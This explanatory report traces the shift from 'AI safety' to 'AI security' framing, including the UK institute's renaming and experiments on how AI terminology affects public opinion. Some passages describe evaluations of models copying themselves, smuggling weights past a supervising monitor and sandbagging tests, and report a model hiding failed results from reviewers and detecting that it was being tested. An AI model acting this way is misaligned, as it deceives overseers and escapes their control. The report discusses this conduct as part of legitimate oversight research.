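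Measures that a country takes in its own interest can also protect others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of an American rule that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, which would also protect the models from criminals. They also point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes out of national self-interest before they negotiated a treaty against such weapons.

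Supporters of the frame can also argue that some problems are urgent enough to justify it. Critics of Buzan and his colleagues have argued this about climate change, which they think governments should treat as an emergency to mobilise enough resources.

### The case against it

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, in which American security agencies would guard the computing centres. But it warns that secrecy can prevent people from checking facts and debating policy. It cites the Cold War, when Americans wrongly feared a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the Soviets feared falling behind on biological weapons. These fears encouraged both sides to build more weapons.

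Even without secrecy, a state can't easily tell whether a rival is arming for defence or attack, so each may arm in response to the other's precautions, leaving both less secure. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up work on artificial general intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells fear that in an extreme case a country might bomb a rival's data centres before it could finish an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage.

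The security frame may also weaken the rules that some of its supporters want. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), major AI companies adopted the language of national security when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon wrote that the country's economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". If leading in AI is a matter of national survival, any rule that slows a company down can look like a danger to the country. Companies can therefore cite security to argue against government control, even though a government can also cite it to justify that control.

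Civil society may also lose its say. When officials classify the evidence about a model, a campaigner for job applicants can't read or dispute it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, think that people outside the companies already have too little say. They argue that developers use routine safety tests to make the public accept products whose safety nobody can guarantee. They are right that no one can test every case, since a program with thirty independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion possible paths, and a language model can receive far more inputs than that. But calling routine tests securitisation stretches the word, because a company that tests its own product isn't asking anyone to suspend the normal rules.

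Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to treat AI as a risk that ordinary politics can manage. They note that many proposed rules, including the duty to report large training runs, don't depend on an emergency, and that makers of aircraft and medicines already accept similar requirements. The security frame is most useful for protecting models from foreign states, which companies can't do alone. It is much less useful for deciding what companies may sell to the public, which involves competing interests that people need to argue about openly.

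### Misuse, bias and obedience

Misuse is the central case when the goal is to protect a country from AI, but it fits less well when the goal is to protect AI systems. Lin and colleagues call it a security failure when someone tricks a model into ignoring its rules and helping with a weapon. If the person simply asks and the model helps, nobody has attacked the model and its data and algorithms are intact, so their formal definition of AI security doesn't cover the harm. They do, however, list preventing intentional misuse among the aims of security.

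The biased hiring tool falls outside both meanings, unless an attacker exploits the bias. Lin and colleagues assign bias to safety, so a government that adopted their terms and funded only security would leave out bias, as well as AI that malfunctions without being attacked, in a power grid for instance. The Center for AI Policy compares focusing only on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

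AI security can mean protecting AI systems, which would help a dictator by stopping his opponents from stealing or disabling the AI he uses against them. It can also mean protecting a country from AI-enabled threats. That would help his neighbours if they did it, but inside his own country he decides what counts as a threat, and he would name his opponents. An obedient AI that finds and silences dissidents could then be his national security programme. Wæver warned in 1993 that states may exploit the language of security to expand their power without justification.

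## From Safety Institute to Security Institute, in Britain and abroad

The body now called AISI had four names in less than two years. The British government announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, as the Bletchley summit ended, and the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Only the last change caused much public argument.

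Before it became the AI Safety Institute in 2023, Britain's AI taskforce was responsible not only for safety research but also for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the last two jobs would stay in the science department while the institute took over the safety research. The body's remit therefore narrowed when "safety" entered its name. The Center for AI Safety was not quite right when it wrote after these changes, in *National Institutions for AI Safety*, that the body's purpose had always been to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks.

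Within that remit, the government defined the risks broadly. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early tests: capabilities that could help people who want to do harm, effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), weak safeguards, and loss of control. One sentence reads, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." In its launch-day announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

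### What Kyle announced in Munich

Britain dropped "safety" from the institute's name in the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris, where JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing". In the same speech, Vance said that AI safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that his own subject was AI opportunity, as Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain found too little "practical clarity" in it about global governance, The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

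Three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. His department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the name would reflect the institute's focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's assistant, Claude, could improve public services.

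In the same press release, the department wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle promised that its work "won't change". Both can be true only if the institute had not focused on bias before.

Kyle made roughly that argument ten days later. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, whose committee oversees his department, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expects of such an organisation. The department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its AI assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI. In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the name better reflected the team's remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on".

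The mention of freedom of speech is odd, because the four areas in the founding paper did not include it. It makes more sense as a message to people who had come to see AI safety as a form of censorship, many of whom supported the new American government. Meyer thought the revised mission was part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump. Kyle's remark to Axios before the announcement, that AI was a technology "to supercharge, not suppress", lends this some support.

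Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the change by itself, because a minister can't arrange a joint team with another ministry and an agreement with an AI company in three days. But British officials could already tell before the speech that "safety" was out of favour in Washington. In 2024 a committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bipartisan bill to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", a name that left out the word. It is plausible that the British government chose the new name to please the Americans, but no minister or official has said so on the record.

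### What the critics said

The main argument against the new name assumes that a public body's name sets its remit, so staff and ministers will drop whatever the name doesn't cover. It also assumes that "security" doesn't cover bias or most other harm to society. If both assumptions are true, the institute must have abandoned work on those harms when it changed its name.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".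 Meyer reported that the Security Institute also no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI running amok.

Heidy Khlaaf didn't mention bias in her statement for the AI Now Institute. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, where an adversary could extract sensitive training data. But she feared that officials would examine these systems superficially "under the banner of security" and approve them before they were ready. She also wanted evaluation to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The Anthropic agreement made that insulation look weak. The department's Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, had negotiated it, but the government presented it together with the reform of the institute, which tests Anthropic's models.

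Others thought the institute still worried too much about risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti said it should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" and taught the world how to use AI.

The government replied that nothing important had changed. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the body since it was a taskforce, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security".

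### The record before February 2025

Hogarth was partly right. The taskforce already had national security experts on its advisory board in 2023, and the Bletchley summit had focused on misuse and loss of control. When the institute described its testing in February 2024, its work on misuse covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, much the same dangers that Kyle listed a year later. It was also already keeping its methods confidential so that companies couldn't prepare their models for the tests.

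But the institute's work always went beyond security. Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), listed societal impacts as one of four areas of testing, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. He also announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to lead the work on societal impacts.

The institute had tested models for bias, too. AI Safety Institute (2024) researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model, acting as the teenager's friend, to recommend a career. They then changed only the parents' occupations or the teenager's sex. One profile was of a teenager interested in French and history:

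| Career the model recommended | Affluent parents | Less affluent parents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | 93% | 13% |
| Historian | 4% | 74% |

The researchers chose career advice because bias there, like bias in hiring tools, could cost somebody money. Many earlier tests of bias were not designed to measure this kind of harm. The institute also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models produced better pictures with the same stereotypes.

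So the institute had done some work on bias, but bias was becoming less of a priority even before the name changed. In the same document, the researchers wrote that they would build on this work with studies of people using AI, concentrating on how it affects their psychology and beliefs. When the government opened a grant scheme for "systemic AI safety" in October 2024, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as its examples. But according to Meyer, the institute had also invited applications on whether AI could reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services.

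### The record afterwards

The institute published a new research agenda in early May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sets out six areas of risk, none of which is bias. Most of the other subjects survived:

| Subject | As the Safety Institute, 2024 | As the Security Institute, from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tested | Tested |
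| Fraud and other ordinary crime | No separate area | A new area, with the Home Office |
| AI that escapes human control | Tested, with demonstrations at Bletchley | Tested, with added research on alignment and control |
| AI that manipulates people | Part of societal impacts | An area of its own |
| Disruption of jobs, markets and services | Grants and some research | A new area, "societal resilience" |
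| Bias | Tested | In none of the six areas |

The new area of societal resilience shows how selective the omission was. Its researchers planned to watch for people relying too much on AI, for shocks to the labour market, and for instability when many AI agents deal with one another. They wanted to concentrate on sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". A job applicant screened by AI is in that position, but discrimination isn't among the examples. Another team planned to find out whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off, but in 2025 the institute no longer proposed to ask whether rich and poor teenagers get the same career advice.

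Grants for research on social harm also continued. The page on "systemic AI safety" stayed online under the institute's new name. BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024), in a later update, reports that the first grants were awarded in February 2025, the month of the renaming. They went to around 20 projects, on subjects that included deepfakes in elections.

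Meyer's report that the institute was turning away from runaway AI proved wrong, though it was a fair reading of the press release, which didn't mention the subject. Kyle corrected it in his letter to Onwurah. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that the country must not ignore this.

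The agenda of May 2025 is much more detailed on this danger than anything the institute had published under its old name. Its researchers had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model had to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a supervising model noticing. They also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They distinguished between a model that misbehaves too rarely for a short test to catch, one that waits until a date when testing is likely to be over, and one that works out that it is being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face is clearly the kind of behaviour this programme covers.

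The AI Security Institute's alignment team explained its plan on an internet forum the day after the agenda came out. The team wrote that it was concerned with AI systems that pursue their own course towards serious harm and are "not under human control", and that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with partners including its Canadian counterpart, Amazon and Anthropic. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents the project as research on AI behaviour and control. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects.

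By 2026 the institute had moved closer to the security services at the top but had kept the scientists it hired under the old name. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Summerfield, who had joined to run the work on societal impacts, was still a research director, and Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher hired at the same time, was chief scientist. The institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

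The institute doesn't publish everything, so these public records are incomplete. Its agenda lists "dual-use science", meaning research that people could also use to cause harm, as one of six areas, but the institute withholds the details. It is unlikely to be working on bias in secret, though, because the minister responsible has announced that it won't work on bias.

### What the name changed

The critics were right about bias but mostly wrong about the rest. Their second premise holds for bias, because nobody expects "security" in its ordinary sense to include discrimination in hiring. Their first premise, that a name sets the remit, is much weaker. If it were true, the institute should have cut its research on alignment, which is a safety problem by most definitions, but it expanded that research. It also started its work on societal resilience after the name change, and had begun to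 move away from bias before it.

The simplest explanation is that ministers decided to drop bias from the institute's work and chose a name to match. The press release's sentence about bias would have had the same effect on that work if the institute had kept "Safety" in its name.

This also answers the charge of concealment, since the government announced what it was leaving out on the day it changed the name. But the institute's published experiments contradict Kyle's claim about the priorities the team had "always" had. His claim made a decision to stop some of the institute's work look like a correction to its name.

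It is less clear whether anyone took over the abandoned work. When Fortune published Meyer's article, the government had not answered his question about who would now monitor bias. In his letter, Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the work on assurance, both of which could lead to better hiring software. He did not name a team that would test the leading models for bias before release. AISI could have done that, because companies give it early access.

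The new name may have had more influence on what outsiders think the institute is for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to support British companies that check AI systems for paying customers. They concede that this would take it "beyond its current remit as a security research body" and that politicians would have to widen its mandate. The Safety Institute of 2023 might have taken on this job without a wider mandate, because it had already promised in its founding paper to work with private companies and improve testing standards.

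They also note that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, according to a Politico report they cite, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Calling the work "security" doesn't give a British body any authority over American companies, and it may even encourage an ally to insist on reviewing models first.

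### The letter of 29 November 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 29 November the institute's directors sent him a warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). At his request, they published it the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament.

Burnham read the main conclusion aloud. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), also quotes their judgement that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The alignment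 team had written something similar eighteen months earlier.

The new element was how fast AI was advancing. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of their evidence. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

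*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's measurements of AI models' cyberattack skills. The length of task that a model could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

Those figures show that AI is doing more of the work and getting better at it, but not that people are losing control. The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra bear more directly on control. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. He also reports that it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. This matters because companies use models to supervise other models. In 85% of runs, the model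 suspected that it was being tested, which makes any good behaviour in those runs harder to interpret. The directors' "highly uncertain" seems right, because they had good evidence that supervision is unreliable now but had to guess how much worse it will get.

The Security Institute's most prominent warning has been about the danger that many people would consider the subject of AI safety in the narrowest sense, rather than about spies, criminals or hostile states.

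### The Manchester Compact

Burnham used the old word too. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. The agreement would rest on a single principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and on four guardrails:

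1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

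Burnham made the announcement days after a cyberattack that officials thought was AI-assisted forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His office used "safety" mainly for keeping control of AI systems and "security" for the bill that would strengthen the country's defences against hackers, though he could easily have presented everything as security. Some researchers recommend roughly this division between accidents and attacks, but the body in charge of the safety part has "Security" in its name.

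"Safety" also suits the G20 better, because China and Russia are members and a government will more readily agree to prevent accidents than to protect its rivals' security. Burnham may have chosen the word for that reason, or simply because it was the familiar term. By late 2026 voters and newspapers were worried about AI running out of control, and most people call that worry "AI safety".

Bias has not returned to the agenda along with the word "safety". None of the four guardrails mentions discrimination, though the last is vague enough to include it. The guardrails also do little to prevent AI from obeying the wrong people. "AI does what people want" doesn't specify which people, and an AI that obeys a dictator is under complete human control. Burnham did say that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, but several G20 members have no such government, so he may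 find it hard to get that into the agreement.

### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as Britain, in November 2023, and the two agreed to work together. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Like the name in the 2024 bill, the new name pairs a word for quality with a word for progress.

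Lutnick explained the change more aggressively than Kyle, who had treated security as the serious core of AI safety, worth keeping when the rest was dropped. Lutnick said that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back.

Yet the two bodies' tasks remained similar. Lutnick told the center to look for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to make voluntary agreements with companies to test their models. He also told it to assess foreign competitors' AI and to resist what he considered burdensome regulation by other governments, two jobs the British institute did not have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention that evaluators in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models.

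### The network and the summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Within seven months, its two best-known members no longer had "safety" in their names. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is clumsy, but it describes what the members all do. It also leaves out "safety", "security" and "institute", so no member has to defend a word that its government has rejected.

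The summits changed names faster:

| Place | Date | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| Paris | February 2025 | AI Action Summit |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit |

The dates in the table don't fit a retreat from safety under American pressure. The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its title while Joe Biden was president and Rishi Sunak was prime minister, and both had set up safety institutes. Safety was still high on the agenda. The summit produced the agreement on the network, and Britain announced £8.5 million there for research on "systemic AI safety", according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Each host also chose its own title, so the series reflects the preferences of four governments rather than a change of mind by one organisation. France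 wanted investment and India wanted to talk about development, and both would probably have chosen broader titles whoever was US president.

### Who kept "safety"

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada all set up AI safety institutes in 2024 and kept the name when Britain and the United States renamed theirs. The Canadian institute and the renamed American center are both abbreviated CAISI, which has caused some confusion. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, after both changes. France's national institute, founded two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich, has *sécurité* in its title, a word that can cover both safety and security.

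The *International AI Safety Report* also kept its name, although the British government had housed its secretariat in the institute. The institute itself continued to use the word "safety". In its research agenda, it calls itself the world's largest government team dedicated to "AI safety and security research". In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to strengthen "frontier AI safety", and that October it described its goal on its home page as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

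In 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from several countries to write *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The subtitle of the next edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), refers to "International Scientific Priorities" for AI that is trustworthy, reliable and secure. The report still covers the risk of losing control of AI and how to evaluate and control highly capable systems.

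## Experiments on whether the words change opinion

When Luke Muehlhauser looked for a replacement for "friendly AI" in 2014, he judged each candidate by imagining how readers would react to it. An experiment can instead measure their reactions by giving the same description different names and randomly assigning which name each reader sees. Small mistakes can spoil the result, as in the American climate experiment, where the verb changed along with the name.

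An experiment that changes the description of the problem along with its name tests a whole message. That is useful to a campaigner writing a leaflet, but a minister who has to name an institute needs an experiment that changes only the name. People often cite results of one kind as if they were the other.

### Identical descriptions

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders, came close to a clean test of names for large-scale risk. It tested terms used in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, it complained that people in the movement had argued about these names mostly from "a priori speculation". Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety groups, paid part of the cost.

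In the second of three studies, published in November 2024, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned about 2,100 American adults to three groups. The first group (690 people) rated names alone, the second (696) rated descriptions without names, and the third (710) rated names and descriptions together. All used a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" were described identically, as a field that tries to reduce threats to civilisation such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. In the group that saw names with descriptions, each person read one of these two names, chosen at random. Rethink Priorities reported that neither name was clearly preferred, but warned that its samples could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The word "existential" may therefore still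 slightly reduce goodwill towards the field.

When shown only the names, Americans rated "global catastrophic risk reduction" just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving". They gave poor ratings to "existential security" and especially to "longtermism", the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Most names got higher ratings when they came with a description, largely because many people had stayed neutral about names they couldn't interpret. An obscure name seems more likely to leave people without an opinion than to put them off.

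"Existential security" was the only name on the list that contained the word "security", but its poor result is weak evidence about the effect of that word. The name shares no word with "global catastrophic risk reduction", and a stranger couldn't tell from it what people in the field do. Its description also differed, with an added promise that the risk to humanity would stay very low.

The third study took place in Britain in the second half of 2024, only months before the government took "Safety" out of its institute's name. About 1,200 adults rated names together with descriptions:

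| Name | Average rating out of 7 | Share of people expected to rate "AI safety" higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

"Pandemic preparedness" was rated about as highly as the top two. So the British public showed no visible dislike of "AI safety" that ministers could have been responding to. But people rated a description as well as a name, and nobody saw the same description under "AI security". They also rated the items side by side, which encourages comparison, so someone who sees a single name in a newspaper may react differently.

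Rethink Priorities also tested whether people could predict these results. It set up six questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on forecasts, using only comparisons in which it had already found a statistically significant difference. The bettors got both American questions right and all four British ones wrong. They were 72% confident, for instance, that Britons would prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety". Their confidence levels implied about two mistakes in six. They made four, though three came from one belief, that the public would find charity more appealing than preventing catastrophes.

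### One system, six names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two stricter experiments, mostly with British participants, on names for the technology rather than for the danger.

In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, without explanation, and rated it from 1 to 5 on six properties. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence and "sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.44. The term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, but only 11% of the variation in how complex it seemed. Some of these differences simply reflect what the words mean. For example, a computer is more familiar than a statistical model because most people own a computer.

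The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human made people treat all the terms alike, as "not a human".

The second experiment is much closer to a clean test. Each of 622 people read one of two short stories about a worker called Chris. In one, a system in a factory assigns him a machine part to check. In the other, a system at a call centre evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls. Within each story only the name of the decision-maker changed. Trust ran from 1 to 7:

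| Who or what decides | Trust when evaluating Chris | Trust when assigning him work |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

When the system evaluated Chris, calling it a statistical model instead of AI raised trust by 1.19 points. The same name received the lowest trust rating when the system only assigned work. Judgements of fairness followed a similar pattern. But Langer and colleagues found no effect of the name on the average answer to seven more specific questions, such as whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The name seems to have changed people's general impression more than their view of how the system treated Chris.

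The system's task mattered about twice as much as its name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher when it assigned work than when it judged work. Each average rests on only 40 to 48 people, so the order of the terms in the middle of the table could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The top-ranked name had an unfair advantage because it included the compliment "sophisticated", which was never added to "artificial intelligence".

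Even so, a company with a biased hiring tool might meet less resistance if it called the tool a statistical model. Langer and colleagues say that people can choose such terms strategically. They expect the effect to shrink when people learn how well a system works, though they didn't test this.

### Style and substance

Besides names, critics also object to describing AI as if it were a person that "thinks" and "decides", because they believe this misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They made two versions of each of several published articles about language models and recommendation systems. One version described AI in human terms and the other didn't, but the content was the same. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.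 The analysis covered 815 people, who answered questions before and after reading.

Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the answers if the text had an effect ÷ probability of the same answers if it had none

A Bayes factor of 10 means the answers are ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there wasn't, and a factor of one tenth means the reverse. An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there was no effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

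The articles on catastrophic risk had a much larger effect. Their 97 readers viewed AI's impact on society less favourably afterwards (Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37), but that result is less reliable because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI.

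A text can change readers' opinions in one sitting, and its claims seem to matter more than how human it makes AI sound. The experiment can't rule out a slow effect from reading language that makes AI sound human every day for years.

### Jobs, children and extinction

People who want laws on AI have a practical reason to test messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so they saw each message about three times on average.

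Messages about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did well, and did so more consistently than any others. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

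The method forces people to choose, which prevents them from calling everything important. But the scores only show how strong each message is relative to the others. A message can finish last and still persuade, and the study had no control group that read no messages. Three messages are also few for a whole theme. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero because people chose the other messages as best and worst almost equally often. Above all, people predicted what would make them act, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't check whether anybody signed anything.

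They have a stake in the answer. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of voters who might take action on AI, one works for the agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations. The paper reads partly as a campaign plan. But they take extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail.

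Trippenbach and colleagues plan to win support for laws through worries about jobs and children, and hope that the same audits, tests and liability rules will also reduce catastrophic risks. Sociologists would call this domain expansion. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that it might not work, because legislators could stop at age limits for chatbots. They also offer three psychological reasons why extinction fails as a message: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to themselves. These reasons may be right, but they come from research on other subjects, and the message test can't show which of them apply.

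### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential danger, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

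The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after correcting for the large number of tests, since with many tests some will look significant by chance.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
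| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential danger seem more credible but did not consistently reduce concern about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the effect was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. The May fall was most likely due to chance, but the May group was half British and the June group entirely American, so a real effect on British readers remains possible.

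Hoes and Gilardi also found that people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read. That fits the low ranking of existential risk in the later message test.

Neither author seems to have been looking for a result that would please people worried about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the finding, reproduces the announcement in which Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom". The main weakness is that the rating scales let a person score every danger highly at once, although time or money spent on one danger can't be spent on another.

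### A story that persuaded

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results of two rounds of focus groups held by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. The groups were made up of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The tests were part of an effort to find the right message, which a real event interrupted in the summer of 2026.

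In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with it. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had sounded like scaremongering now seemed real.

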